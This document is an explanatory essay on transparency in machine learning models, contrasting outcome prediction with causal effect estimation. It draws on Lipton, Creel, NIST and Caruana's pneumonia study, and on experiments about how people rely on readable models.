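# Transparency in machine learning models, predictive and causal

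## What is the difference between predicting an outcome and estimating an effect?

Machine learning fits models to data using algorithms that determine most of a model's details, which a statistician would once have chosen by hand. Some of these models are short enough to read, but others have so many parts that nobody, including their builders, can explain in general terms how they turn an input into an output. Transparency is the degree to which people can get useful information about how a model works.

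Most writing on transparency concerns predictive models, which estimate an outcome, such as whether a borrower will default or what a worker will earn. Causal models, a newer branch of machine learning, estimate how an action would change an outcome and for whom. *Transparency Challenges in Policy Evaluation with Causal Machine Learning* (Rehill and Biddle, 2023) examines whether the reasons for wanting transparency, and the tools for achieving it, still apply to causal models. That is hard to judge without understanding how the two tasks differ, and the difference is easy to miss because both use much the same algorithms.

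### Predicting from examples

Supervised learning starts with cases whose covariates (recorded characteristics of a person or other unit) and outcomes are both known. An algorithm looks for a rule that predicts the outcomes from the covariates, and the analyst applies that rule to new cases whose outcomes are unknown.

In an invented example, a city offers a job-training programme and records two covariates for each resident, age and command of the local language. These divide the residents into four groups of equal size. Without the programme, weak speakers earn 1,500 a month if they are 30 or over and 1,300 if younger; good speakers earn 2,300 if they are 30 or over and 1,700 if younger.

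A linear regression multiplies each covariate by a coefficient and adds up the results. Fitted to these earnings, it predicts 1,200 a month for a young weak speaker, and adds 400 for being 30 or over and 600 for speaking well. Anyone can read this model, but its predictions are off by 100 for every group, because being older adds 600 a month for good speakers and only 200 for weak ones, and a single age coefficient averages the two. A statistician who suspected this could add a term for the combination of age and speaking ability.

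A decision tree does not require any such suspicion. It sorts cases by yes-or-no questions, and at each step the algorithm picks the covariate and cut-off that most reduce the prediction error. Here the first question is about language and the next is about age. Each of the four leaves (end points) predicts the average earnings of the training cases that reach it, and all four predictions are exactly right.

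Real data are noisy and often have dozens of covariates, so an algorithm can keep splitting until it has fitted the noise in its training cases. Statisticians call this overfitting, and IZA World of Labor's *Machine learning for causal inference in economics* compares it to a student who has memorised the mock exam and stumbles over slightly different questions. The usual safeguard is to train the model on some of the cases and test it on the rest. In cross-validation, the analyst splits the data into several parts and uses each part once as the test set. These checks work because the correct answers for the test cases are known.

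Single trees are unstable. Breiman (2001), the statistician behind random forests, found that removing a random 2–3% of the training data could produce quite a different tree with almost the same error. A random forest makes use of this instability by growing many trees, each on a randomly altered version of the data and with a random subset of covariates available at each split. It then averages their predictions, or takes a vote when predicting categories. In Breiman's comparison on ten data sets, a single tree misclassified 12.4% of test cases in a letter-recognition task, while the forest misclassified 3.4%. The gain was smaller on a diabetes data set, where the error fell from 25.3% to 24.2%.

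Forests lose the interpretability of single trees. Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability and forests an F. He had once shown a large tree of court delays to Colorado judges, and one of them said on leaving that he had known all along about the slow district it singled out. No one could recognize such a pattern by reading a forest. Each of its trees is still a readable list of questions, but a prediction averages over perhaps thousands of trees, with different questions in different orders, so following one tree reveals very little about the average. Rehill and Biddle call a model a black box when people can give no general explanation of how it reaches its estimates, even if they can sometimes explain a single estimate.

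### Two outcomes for every person

The city cannot decide whom to train from a model of earnings alone, however accurate it is. Feuerriegel, Frauen and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction in medicine in *Causal machine learning for predicting treatment outcomes*. A conventional model can estimate a patient's risk of developing diabetes, but a doctor deciding on a drug wants to know how that risk would change if the patient took it.

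Statisticians express this with two potential outcomes for each resident: Y(1), their earnings if they take the programme, and Y(0), their earnings if they do not. The programme's effect on a resident is the difference Y(1) − Y(0), which the literature calls a treatment effect whatever the intervention. Holland (1986) insisted in *Statistics and Causal Inference* that an effect is always relative to some alternative, which here is no programme. In the invented city, the programme adds 100 a month to the earnings of weak speakers and 300 to those of good speakers, at any age.

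| Group | Without programme, Y(0) | With programme, Y(1) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 or over, weak language | 1,500 | 1,600 | 100 |
| Under 30, weak language | 1,300 | 1,400 | 100 |
| 30 or over, good language | 2,300 | 2,600 | 300 |
| Under 30, good language | 1,700 | 2,000 | 300 |

The average treatment effect, or ATE, is the mean of the effect over the whole population, E[Y(1) − Y(0)]. With four equal groups it is 200. The conditional average treatment effect, or CATE, is the mean among units that share given covariates:

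τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

For weak speakers the CATE is 100 and for good speakers it is 300.

Age is a strong predictor of earnings, with residents of 30 or over making 400 a month more on average than younger ones. Yet the programme's average effect is 200 in both age bands, and within each language group it is identical at every age. Language, unlike age, is therefore an effect modifier, a covariate with which the size of the effect varies. A tree for earnings has to split on both age and language, while a tree for the effect could split on language alone. Someone who learned from a perfectly transparent earnings model that age matters, and concluded that the programme should select by age, would have mistaken a predictor of earnings for a modifier of the effect.

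The CATE is still an average, and people with identical covariates can gain different amounts. *Flexible machine learning estimation of conditional average treatment effects* (2022) splits each person's effect into the CATE and an individual deviation, and no data can reveal that deviation without further assumptions. Holland had already noted that if effects vary widely, the average may be irrelevant to a particular unit.

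Confusing the two tasks can be costly. Suppose the city has places for half its residents and gives them to those with the lowest predicted earnings. All the places go to weak speakers, and each yields 100 a month. Had the city chosen by estimated effect, each place would have yielded 300. (It might still prefer the weak speakers on grounds of need, but then it should know what the preference costs.)

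In *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023) analysed trials with over 53,000 college students in New York, a random share of whom received texts and emails reminding them to renew their financial aid applications. In 2017 the reminders raised on-time filing by 6.4 percentage points, from 37%. The economists then estimated what would have happened if only half the students had received reminders. Picking the half with the highest estimated effects would have kept about 68% of the gain, compared with 50% for a random half. Picking the students least likely to file, who might seem to need the reminders most, did very poorly, because the reminders worked better on students who were already fairly likely to file.

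Outcome predictions can still be useful for such decisions. Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021), in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same*, point out that outcomes are usually less noisy than effects and so easier to model. If the covariates that predict the outcome also predict the effect, ranking people by predicted outcome can select them better than ranking them by an unreliable effect estimate. The student trials partly support this, since the best policy, which achieved around 75% of the full gain, came from a simple model built on predicted filing rates. But this approach requires knowing whether people with higher predicted outcomes have larger or smaller effects, which Athey and colleagues knew because they had experimental data.

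### No answer key for effects

The table above can fill in both earnings columns only because the example is invented. In real records each resident has either taken the programme or not, so one of the two columns is always blank. Holland named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference: nobody can observe both Y(1) and Y(0) on the same unit, so nobody can observe the effect. In one of his examples, a fourth grader spends a year on a new arithmetic course and takes a test at the end. Nobody can observe what the same child would have scored that year under the old course.

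This changes how a model can be tested. An analyst who predicts that a resident will earn 1,700 can later look up what she earned. He can't do the same for an estimate that the programme adds 300 to her earnings. If she takes the programme and earns 2,000, he can't observe the 1,700 she would have earned without it.

Researchers have workarounds for testing a causal model, but none is fully satisfying. They can simulate data with effects they choose. *RealCause* (2020), a paper on benchmarks for causal methods, takes this approach, but Feuerriegel and colleagues warn that simulated patients do not capture the course of real diseases. Researchers can also score the model on the outcomes that did occur, but this does not test its estimate of the effect. Or they can use a second model to fill in the missing outcomes and compare the first model's effects with the effects calculated that way,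 but the result then depends on the second model.

Randomised experiments allow a better check on estimated effects, but only for groups, not for any single student. Athey and colleagues estimated the effect of a reminder on each student, using a model fitted without that student's data. They then sorted the students into quarters by estimated effect and compared reminded with unreminded students within each quarter. They also ran a regression whose slope would be one if the estimates were correctly scaled and zero if the estimated variation were spurious. The slopes were between 0.55 and 0.79, so the model had found real differences between students but had exaggerated them.

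Fernández-Loría (2025), in *Causal Inference Isn't Special*, disputes that the missing outcome sets causal work apart and argues that causal inference is a special case of prediction. Predictive modellers also estimate unseen outcomes, and they too must assume that patterns from one set of cases hold in another. He attributes the difficulty to a familiar problem of biased training data, since the recorded outcomes come from people who were selected, or selected themselves, into one condition or the other. This is a persuasive account of how estimation works, but causal estimates are still harder to check than forecasts, whose outcomes usually become known later. *From controlled to undisciplined data* (2020) observes that ordinary methods for missing values differ from causal ones because no data set will ever contain both potential outcomes for the same unit.

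### What an analyst has to assume

We never observe both potential outcomes for the same person, so every estimate compares different people, who may have differed from the start. Suppose caseworkers in the invented city send three quarters of the weak speakers and one quarter of the good speakers to training, without regard to age. Participants then earn 1,700 on average, and non-participants earn 1,850. The raw difference is −150, even though the programme raises everyone's earnings by at least 100.

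Estimating the true effect from such records requires three assumptions. When they hold, statisticians call the effect identified, meaning that enough data would determine it.

Consistency means that the outcome recorded for a participant is that person's Y(1), and the outcome recorded for a non-participant is their Y(0). It fails if the programme comes in several versions, such as a good course and a bad one under the same name. It also fails if one person's training affects another's earnings, for instance because graduates compete for the same few jobs. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) notes that randomising who takes part does not guarantee consistency.

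The second assumption is that there is no unmeasured confounding. Confounding is distortion by factors that influence both who receives the treatment and the outcome, as language skill does in the caseworkers' scheme. Because language skill is on record, the analyst can compare people with similar skill. The gap is 100 among weak speakers and 300 among good ones, and the average of the two is the correct 200. If the caseworkers had selected people by motivation, which no one recorded, the analyst could not have made this adjustment. Feuerriegel and colleagues stress that unmeasured confounding can change the sign of an estimate as well as its size.

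Finally, overlap requires that every kind of unit has some chance of being treated and some of not being treated. If no good speaker under 30 ever took the programme, the records would contain no data on how it affects them, so any estimate for that group would be extrapolation.

Random assignment ensures overlap and removes confounding by design. Without it, analysts can check overlap by estimating each unit's probability of treatment and looking for values near zero or one. They cannot check the data for unmeasured confounders in the same way, but they can argue against them from knowledge of how units came to be treated, or calculate how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain away the result.

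All of these requirements still apply to a more flexible algorithm, but it can find variation in effects that nobody thought to specify in advance. The most widely used method for this, the causal forest, uses the same kind of tree ensemble that Breiman graded F for interpretability.

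## What does it mean to call a model transparent?

Almost everyone would call a random forest opaque, but people disagree about what would make it transparent. Some want to be able to work out a prediction by hand, others want to know what each number in the model stands for, and others want to be sure that refitting the model next year will not produce a very different one. Researchers have used "transparent" for all three properties, although a model can have one without the others.

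Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that papers on machine learning often declared models interpretable without saying what they meant. After reading the literature, he concluded that the papers did not share an unstated meaning either. He used "transparency" to mean some understanding of the mechanism by which a model works. That understanding can be of the whole model, of its parts, or of the algorithm that fits it.

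### The whole, the parts and the fitting

A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters (the numbers set during training) and work through every calculation to the prediction in reasonable time. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but he argues that human cognition is so limited that people can disagree about the time by only several orders of magnitude. Many models are still clearly too large to simulate, since the largest have billions of parameters.

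Trees complicate the definition because a tree can be huge even when each path through it is short. A tree with twenty levels of questions can have over a million leaves, yet any one prediction takes only twenty answers. Lipton therefore allows for two kinds of simulatability, one based on the size of the model and the other on the work needed to make a prediction. Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, objects that being able to follow one path does not make the whole model transparent. For example, the only path anyone can follow in a program might be the one that immediately returns an error message. She is right if the aim is to know how the tree treats people in general, but someone who cares only about their own prediction may need only the twenty answers.

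Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has a meaning a person can state. For example, a question in a medical decision tree might pick out all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150, and a coefficient in a linear model gives the strength of association between a covariate and the outcome. A model built on anonymous or heavily engineered covariates is not decomposable, because its inputs lack such a meaning.

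Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. The error of a linear regression, plotted against its coefficients, forms a bowl with a single lowest point, and fitting can be proved to reach that point on any dataset in which no covariate is a linear combination of the others. If one is, many sets of coefficients fit equally well. Lipton contrasts this with deep neural networks, whose training procedures work well in practice but are not guaranteed to work on a new problem. The difference matters most for a model that has to be refitted automatically as new data arrive.

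Lipton distinguishes these three kinds of transparency from post-hoc explanation, which provides information about a trained model's outputs without necessarily revealing how the model works. For example, a diagnostic system might show earlier tumours that resemble the new one. He observes that humans have none of the three. People explain their decisions after the fact, and the process that produces the explanation may be distinct from the one that produced the decision.

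### Four models compared

The table applies the three definitions to the invented city's four-leaf earnings tree and to three larger models. The neural network in the last row passes its inputs through layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the values it receives and applies a simple function to the result.

| Model | Simulatable | Decomposable | Algorithmically transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
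| Four-leaf tree | Yes, in seconds | Yes | Partly |
| Linear regression with 5,000 weights | No | Yes, if the covariates have plain meanings | Yes |
| Forest of 1,000 trees, each ten levels deep | No | Only on a literal reading | Partly |
| Large neural network | No | At most its inputs | No |

The four-leaf tree falls short only in how it is trained. The usual algorithm picks the best split at each step and never revises earlier splits, so it can miss a better tree of the same size. It returns the same tree from the same data, but Breiman found that this kind of training is unstable, so slightly different data may produce a dissimilar tree.

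Someone who needs ten seconds to multiply a covariate by its weight and add the result would take almost fourteen hours to compute one prediction from the linear regression. Few people would call that a reasonable amount of time, even though every step is simple arithmetic.

If the covariates have plain names, every question and leaf in the forest has a meaning. The forest then satisfies the wording of Lipton's definition of decomposability, even though nobody could understand its million or so leaves all at once. Its training involves random draws, so two runs produce different trees, although the average over many trees varies little.

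Size accounts for most of the failures in the table, and this is the core of Lipton's argument that no family of models is transparent by nature. A linear model with enough covariates, an unwieldy list of rules or a deep enough tree can all be less transparent than a compact neural network. He accepts the popular claim that linear models are more interpretable than deep networks only for algorithmic transparency. He also sees a trade-off, because linear models often need heavily engineered covariates to match the accuracy of networks that work on raw data. He slightly overstates the case for networks here, because raw inputs satisfy only part of the definition of decomposability, and a single weight deep inside a large network seldom has a meaning anyone can state.

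A short linear model with plainly named covariates can still mislead its readers. In Lipton's example, a model of flu risk, the coefficient on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or immunodeficiency. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a health service has records on 1,000 old people, 80% of them vaccinated, and 1,000 young people, 20% of them vaccinated. Among the old, 12% of the vaccinated and 20% of the unvaccinated catch flu. Among the young, the figures are 3% and 5%.

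Overall, 10.2% of the vaccinated catch flu, compared with 8.0% of the unvaccinated, so a linear regression on vaccination alone gives it a coefficient of +2.2 percentage points. Adding an indicator for old age changes the coefficient to −5 points. Both models are simulatable, and both coefficients correctly describe the records. The first is the raw gap, and the second is the average gap among people of similar age. The sign changes because old people are more likely both to have the vaccine and to catch flu, the same kind of confounding as in the caseworkers' training scheme. To interpret a coefficient, a reader has to know which other covariates the model includes, and to interpret it as an effect she also has to know which ones its builder left out.

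### Are the three levels nested?

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019), a survey of about 400 works, adopts Lipton's three levels of transparency and adds that they are nested, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and every decomposable model is also algorithmically transparent. If that were true, anyone who had worked through a model by hand could take the other two kinds of transparency for granted.

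It seems easy to find models that are simulatable but not decomposable. Suppose a bank protects its customers' privacy by releasing data with the covariates labelled V1, V2 and V3, and an analyst fits a linear model with three coefficients. Anyone can compute the model's predictions by hand, but nobody outside the bank can say what V2 is.

A very small neural network raises a different problem. Let *o* be 1 for residents of 30 or over and 0 for younger ones, and let *g* be 1 for good speakers and 0 for weak ones. Three units and an output are enough to predict earnings in the invented city:

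h₁ = max(0, o)

h₂ = max(0, g)

h₃ = max(0, o + g − 1)

earnings = 1,300 + 200h₁ + 400h₂ + 400h₃

The unit h₃ equals 1 only for good speakers of 30 or over, who earn 400 more than we would expect from the separate contributions of age and language. The network has thirteen parameters, counting those equal to zero, and makes the same four predictions as the tree. A person can work through it in less than a minute. But if an analyst trained a network of this shape in the usual way, from random starting weights, she could get different parameters on each attempt and sometimes a poor fit. The network would then be simulatable but not algorithmically transparent in Lipton's sense.

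(A single unit would not work as a counterexample. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues count such a network as simulatable, and Creel notes that there are formal guarantees about what it can learn. Those proofs do not carry over to a network with a hidden layer, even one this small.)

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues could reply that they use the words differently. They call a decomposable model simulatable when it is compact enough to think about as a whole, so their definition excludes the bank's model. They also describe algorithmic transparency as the user's ability to understand how the model gets from any input to its output. Anyone who can run the small network by hand understands that, so the nesting is almost trivially true on this reading. But they illustrate the term with the error surface of linear models and the heuristic training of deep networks, which both concern training. They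 therefore use the term for both running a model and training it, and their claim holds only for the first.

Later writers mostly apply the term "algorithmic transparency" to how a model runs. Belle and Papantonis (2020), in *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning*, a survey aimed at industry, give the example of nearest neighbours, a method that finds the recorded cases most similar to a new one and copies their class. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) use the term in the same way in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, which compares sixteen interpretable methods on 216 data sets and labels each with the level of transparency that fits it best. They class trees as simulatable and linear models as decomposable. They class nearest neighbours as algorithmically transparent because its route from input to output is fully visible. They say they are following Lipton, but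 his definition concerned the learning algorithm, and nearest neighbours hardly has one, since its training consists of storing the data.

Billa and colleagues' list also includes symbolic regression, a real counterpart to the small network. This method searches for a short formula that fits the data, and they class it as simulatable. The software they used evolves populations of candidate formulas, so another run may well produce a different formula. A person can work through the resulting formula by hand even if they can't predict what the search would produce from next year's data.

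This newer meaning is also hard to apply consistently. A forest's route from input to output is as open as that of nearest neighbours, because anyone with the model can run a case through every tree and average the answers. Anyone with a neural network's weights can likewise trace each multiplication. Yet Belle and Papantonis mark all three levels as "not applicable" to tree ensembles and multilayer networks. To justify that, they need a stricter test than openness, such as some grasp of why the calculations lead to the result. Creel draws this distinction for networks. Someone with the weights could trace a new image through a small network and predict how it will be classified, but still not know why the network gets it right or how much each unit contributed.

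The argument over nesting is therefore mostly about words, and anyone can settle it by saying which process they mean. The disagreement over whether following every step amounts to understanding is more substantive, because it concerns what people need to know. Rehill and Biddle use "algorithmic transparency" in Lipton's original sense, and want users of causal models to have it as well as an understanding of the fitted model. They argue that an analyst should be able to challenge every step from the data to the estimate, and most of those steps happen during fitting.

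### Secrecy, code and data

Lipton's definitions all assume a reader who has access to the model and the skill to follow it. *How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) starts from systems that affect the public, such as credit scoring and fraud detection, where people often have neither. Burrell distinguishes three forms of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy, and opacity that comes from the characteristics and scale of machine learning.

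Even the four-leaf tree can be opaque in the first two ways. If the city refuses to publish it, residents cannot learn how it works, however simple it is. If the city publishes it only as computer code, many residents still cannot read it. Disclosure solves secrecy, and a plain-language version or some teaching solves illiteracy, but neither would do much to make a forest of a thousand trees understandable. Mann, Crook and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems*, likewise argue that the best way to make a system transparent depends on what makes it opaque.

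Creel sets secrecy and illiteracy aside to concentrate on opacity that troubles even skilled builders and users. She divides transparency by what people know about a program:

- Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs.
- Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm.
- Run transparency is knowledge of what happened when the code ran on a particular machine with particular data.

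She argues that each can occur without the others, using examples from working science. Researchers on the Dark Energy Survey, an astronomy project, implemented the same model in two standard software packages and compared the results. They found coding errors that cosmologists had not known about, even though they knew which model the packages were supposed to compute. Her other example is telescopes carried by balloons, where cosmic rays flip bits in the electronics. These errors don't show up in the algorithm or the code, so finding them requires knowledge of the hardware and of the data stored during that flight.

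Run transparency also covers the input data. Courts have used risk scores that draw on a defendant's previous arrests to predict reoffending. If people of different races are not equally likely to be arrested for the same crime, the scores reflect that difference. Creel points out that inspecting the algorithm or the code would not reveal this bias, because it comes from how the data were collected.

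The same could happen with the city's tree. If the software stores a missing date of birth as age zero, every resident without a recorded birth date goes down the branch for people under 30, and some get a badly wrong prediction. Someone with the tree on paper could simulate it perfectly and explain every part without noticing the error. Lipton's three levels don't cover this problem because they describe the model and its training but leave out the surrounding software and records. His scheme makes finer distinctions about training than Creel's, though. Her functional transparency covers both the learning algorithm and the model it learns, and she encourages others to subdivide it where that helps.

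### Information for whom?

Official definitions focus even less on how a model works. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a widely used framework for managing AI risks. One chapter, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), defines transparency as the extent to which information about a system and its outputs is available to the people who interact with it, whether or not they know they are doing so. This information ranges from training data and model structure to intended uses and who decided to deploy the system.

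By this definition, a city that runs a neural network may have a transparent system if it documents the network thoroughly and tells residents about it, but a city that secretly applies a four-leaf decision tree does not. Under Lipton's definitions, only the tree is transparent.

Part of this conflict is only a difference in vocabulary, which readers can translate without giving up any belief about models. NIST uses "transparency" for what happened in a system, "explainability" for how it reached a decision, and "interpretability" for why it did so and what the output means to the user. Much of what Lipton calls transparency is therefore explainability in NIST's terms. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues treat interpretability and transparency as roughly the same property and reserve "explainability" for active efforts to clarify a model.

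Even with translation, the available information may not be enough. A city could publish every weight of its neural network without helping residents understand why they were refused a place. NIST's 2023 framework, which is being revised, allows for this by requiring "meaningful" transparency to suit the recipient's role and knowledge. ISO's *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025) takes a similar approach, classifying items of information about an AI system and relating them to the objectives of different stakeholders.

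Rehill and Biddle define transparency as an ability to get useful information about the workings of a black-box model, which falls between Lipton's definition and NIST's. The information must concern how the model works but can take any form that helps, so a post-hoc explanation can provide transparency. Lipton would agree that such an explanation may be useful but would call it something else. Neither label determines whether the explanation is true to the model. "Useful" also implies a user with a purpose, so Rehill and Biddle distinguish transparency for analysts and decision-makers from transparency for people subject to a policy.

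Several writers include the audience in their definitions. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define explainability relative to a given audience. They hold that a logistic regression meets all three levels of transparency, but concede that non-experts may still need charts to follow it. The philosopher Paul Humphreys, whose work Creel discusses, calls a process opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know everything relevant about it. By his definition, the model built on V1, V2 and V3 is opaque to the outside analyst but may be transparent to a bank employee who has the key. Lipton writes of what "a human" can do without saying which human, so his definitions do not distinguish the analyst from the employee.

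This makes transparency harder to measure. Billa and colleagues did not score the interpretability of their sixteen methods, because no objective measure is generally accepted. They used structural stand-ins instead, such as the number of terms in a linear model or the size of a tree, and limited ordinary trees to six levels of questions. Such limits are easy to enforce, but they are the same for every reader. A tree with six levels can have 64 leaves, and a busy caseworker might never get through one that a statistician could study in an afternoon.

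Even if transparency depends on the audience, whether a model is transparent can have a firm answer once someone specifies the person and what she needs to know. In the invented city, a resident who was refused a training place wants to know which leaf she fell into and whether the city had her details right, so she needs only her path through the tree and the record of that run. An auditor checking how the city treats weak speakers needs the whole tree and the data behind it. The analyst who refits the model every year also has to know how much the tree is likely to change, so she needs to understand the training algorithm.

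## How does transparency help people understand a model?

Telling the refused resident, the auditor and the analyst that the city's tree predicts earnings very accurately would not give any of them what they wanted. Lipton thinks this is generally why people ask for interpretations. Anyone can compute the usual measures of a model from just its predictions and the true outcomes, even if the model is a black box, so people who still want an interpretation must care about something those measures leave out. For instance, an employer wants a hiring model to pick productive people within the limits of law and ethics, but legality and ethics are hard to turn into a number that an algorithm can maximise.

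### What accuracy leaves out

Some researchers say that people need to understand a model before they can trust it. Lipton says that if trust means confidence that the model performs well, a good test score should be enough, and if it means feeling at ease, people could trust a model for no good reason. He suggests a more useful meaning, in which trust depends on which cases a model gets wrong as well as how many. Suppose a city's model and a caseworker each judge 90 cases out of 100 correctly. If they fail on the same ten, the city can hand the decision to the model without causing new errors. If the model fails on ten cases that the caseworker finds easy, someone should keep checking it. The model's accuracy is 90% either way, so the city needs other information to learn which cases it gets wrong.

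A test score may also stop being valid when conditions change. Analysts usually pick their test cases at random from the same records as the training cases, so the score applies only to a world that resembles those records. Lipton's example is credit scoring, where people respond to the model itself. A borrower who owes 3,000 on a credit limit of 6,000 is using half of it. If she persuades the bank to double the limit, she is using a quarter, and her score may rise although she is no better able to repay. An analyst who can see that the model rewards low ratios can predict that borrowers will do this. (So can the borrowers.)

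Other purposes concern what people can learn from a model. Lipton compares a bare prediction to the advice of a supervisor who tells a doctoral student where to submit a paper without giving a reason. The student can follow or ignore the advice, but she can't combine it with what she knows. A scientist may want hypotheses that further research could test, such as a link between smoking and lung cancer that shows up in a regression. Lipton also lists fairness, which matters most to people who oversee a model or live with its decisions.

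### The asthma rule

Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), describe a case in which a readable model revealed an error that accuracy tests would have missed. In the mid-1990s, a large project set out to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one data set their AUC was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor.)

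The project also tried a method that produces readable rules, one of which was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the pattern in the records was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that it lowered their risk of dying below that of the general population.

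An accuracy test would not have caught this, as an invented example shows. Suppose 6% of asthmatics die when they go straight to intensive care, but 20% would die if they went home. Among other patients, 11% die. A model that gives asthmatics a risk of 6% is exactly right about both the training cases and the test cases, because the asthmatics in both went to intensive care. But if a hospital uses the model to decide whom to send home, it will send the asthmatics home first, and 14 more of every hundred asthmatics will die.

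The model estimates a patient's risk under the care such patients usually received, but triage depends on the risk if the patient goes home. Caruana (2022) later pointed out that the same kind of model is correct for a health insurer but needs repair before a doctor uses it to choose treatment. The insurer wants to know how patients will fare under the usual care and does not plan to change that care.

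The researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned the asthma pattern. They knew several ways to fix it, such as retraining without asthmatics or leaving out the asthma covariate. They still rejected the networks, because they couldn't tell what else might need fixing. For example, if pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, the networks might have recommended sending them home. The project used a logistic regression model instead. That model had also learned the asthma pattern, but anyone could see the weight on asthma and change its sign.

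Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's data sets with a more flexible kind of readable model. It adds up a separate curve for each covariate and a heat map for each of a few selected pairs:

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a baseline, fⱼ is the curve for covariate j, and fᵢⱼ is the heat map for the pair i and j. The model, trained on 9,847 patients with 46 covariates, had an AUC of 0.857 on another 4,352 patients, slightly above the 0.846 of a random forest. The asthma pattern appeared again, as did lower risks for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which may have the same explanation. The original project also had readable models but had not recognised the last two problems.

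The odd shape of the heart rate curve led the researchers to a different kind of error. When they checked the data, they found no patient with a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Apparently someone had coded both normal and missing readings as zero.

Both discoveries depended on readers who knew enough medicine to be surprised. They could have missed a false pattern that matched medical opinion, even in the most readable model. The asthma error was also easier to find than to correct. An expert can delete the asthma term or redraw it to show a higher risk, but the records include too few asthmatics treated at home to show how much higher. The expert has to estimate that from judgement or other research.

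### Reading a pattern as a cause

Caruana and colleagues warn that people are tempted to interpret readable models causally. Their pneumonia model assigned a lower risk to patients with no recorded measurement of blood urea nitrogen, a substance that builds up when the kidneys fail. The researchers suspect that doctors don't order the test for patients who look healthy. Skipping the test would not lower a patient's risk, but this pattern appears in the model in the same form as the effect of a high fever.

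This is because the algorithm that trains a predictive model keeps whatever reduces the prediction error, and a covariate that is only correlated with a cause can reduce it just as much as the cause. The curves can also change when the analyst adds or removes other covariates, as the vaccination coefficient did in the flu example.

Most examples are harder to judge than the blood test. The model's risk curve for age has a small jump at 67. Caruana and colleagues suggest that people who retired at about 65 may have changed their insurance or their activity and so sought treatment later. But the jump could also come from overfitting or an unrecorded variable, and the curve alone can't show which explanation is right. Transparency helps scientists here by giving them a question to investigate with other data.

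### Do people catch more mistakes when they can see the model?

The pneumonia researchers were experts with time to examine a model. Many people instead use a model one case at a time and have to decide whether to follow it. They can follow the model when it is wrong (over-reliance) or override it when it is right (under-reliance). Seeing how the model works might reduce both errors.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this hope in four experiments with 3,800 online workers. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear regression. Some saw a model with two covariates, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others saw one with eight. Some could see the model's coefficients, and others saw it as a black box. Everyone in these groups saw the same apartments and,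 with rare exceptions, the same predictions, so differences in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. Those who saw the coefficients of the two-covariate model were clearly best at guessing its predictions, so it was more simulatable in practice as well as by definition. But they followed it no more closely than other participants followed the eight-covariate black box. People with a model priced ordinary apartments better than people without one, but worse than the model alone, so on average they would have done better to copy its predictions.

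The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model adds 350,000 dollars for every bathroom, even if few people could live in the apartment, so its prediction was far too high. Participants who saw the coefficients could see how much each bathroom added, yet they corrected the prediction less than participants with a black box did. Later experiments varied the conditions to find out why.

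| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Effect of visible coefficients on correcting the three-bathroom mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Less correction |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical US levels | Less correction |
| 3 | 1,000 | Participants priced every apartment before seeing any model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half the participants saw a warning about unusual layouts | Less correction without the warning, no significant difference with it |

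Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two explanations for the harm from visible coefficients. People who could simulate the model well had just written down a price that was much too high, and they may have stuck near it. Alternatively, the coefficients may have distracted them from the strange layout. The fourth experiment dropped the guessing step and the harm remained, so anchoring on that guess can't fully explain it. The warning removed the harm, as expected if people had overlooked the layout. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight coefficients also did worst at simulating the model and at pricing ordinary apartments, though the researchers had not planned that comparison.

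The third experiment also measured how far people moved towards the model's advice. Someone who first says 800,000, sees a prediction of 1,200,000 and settles on 1,000,000 has moved halfway, which is a "weight of advice" of 0.5. The average weight did not differ significantly between the readable two-covariate model and the eight-covariate black box.

In *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019), 554 online participants estimated how likely defendants were to be rearrested or miss their court date if released before trial. Only some of them saw a risk model's prediction. Each estimate was scored as 1 − (estimate − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the defendant was rearrested or missed court and 0 otherwise, so an estimate of 50% always scores 0.75.

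People without the model averaged 0.756, barely better than that. People who saw its predictions averaged 0.786, and the model alone scored 0.807. Only 23.7% of those who saw the predictions outperformed the model on their cases. Their opinions of its accuracy were not significantly related to its actual accuracy on those cases, and across both groups the more confident participants tended to perform worse. If people can't tell when they or the model are likely to be right, they have little basis for deciding when to override it.

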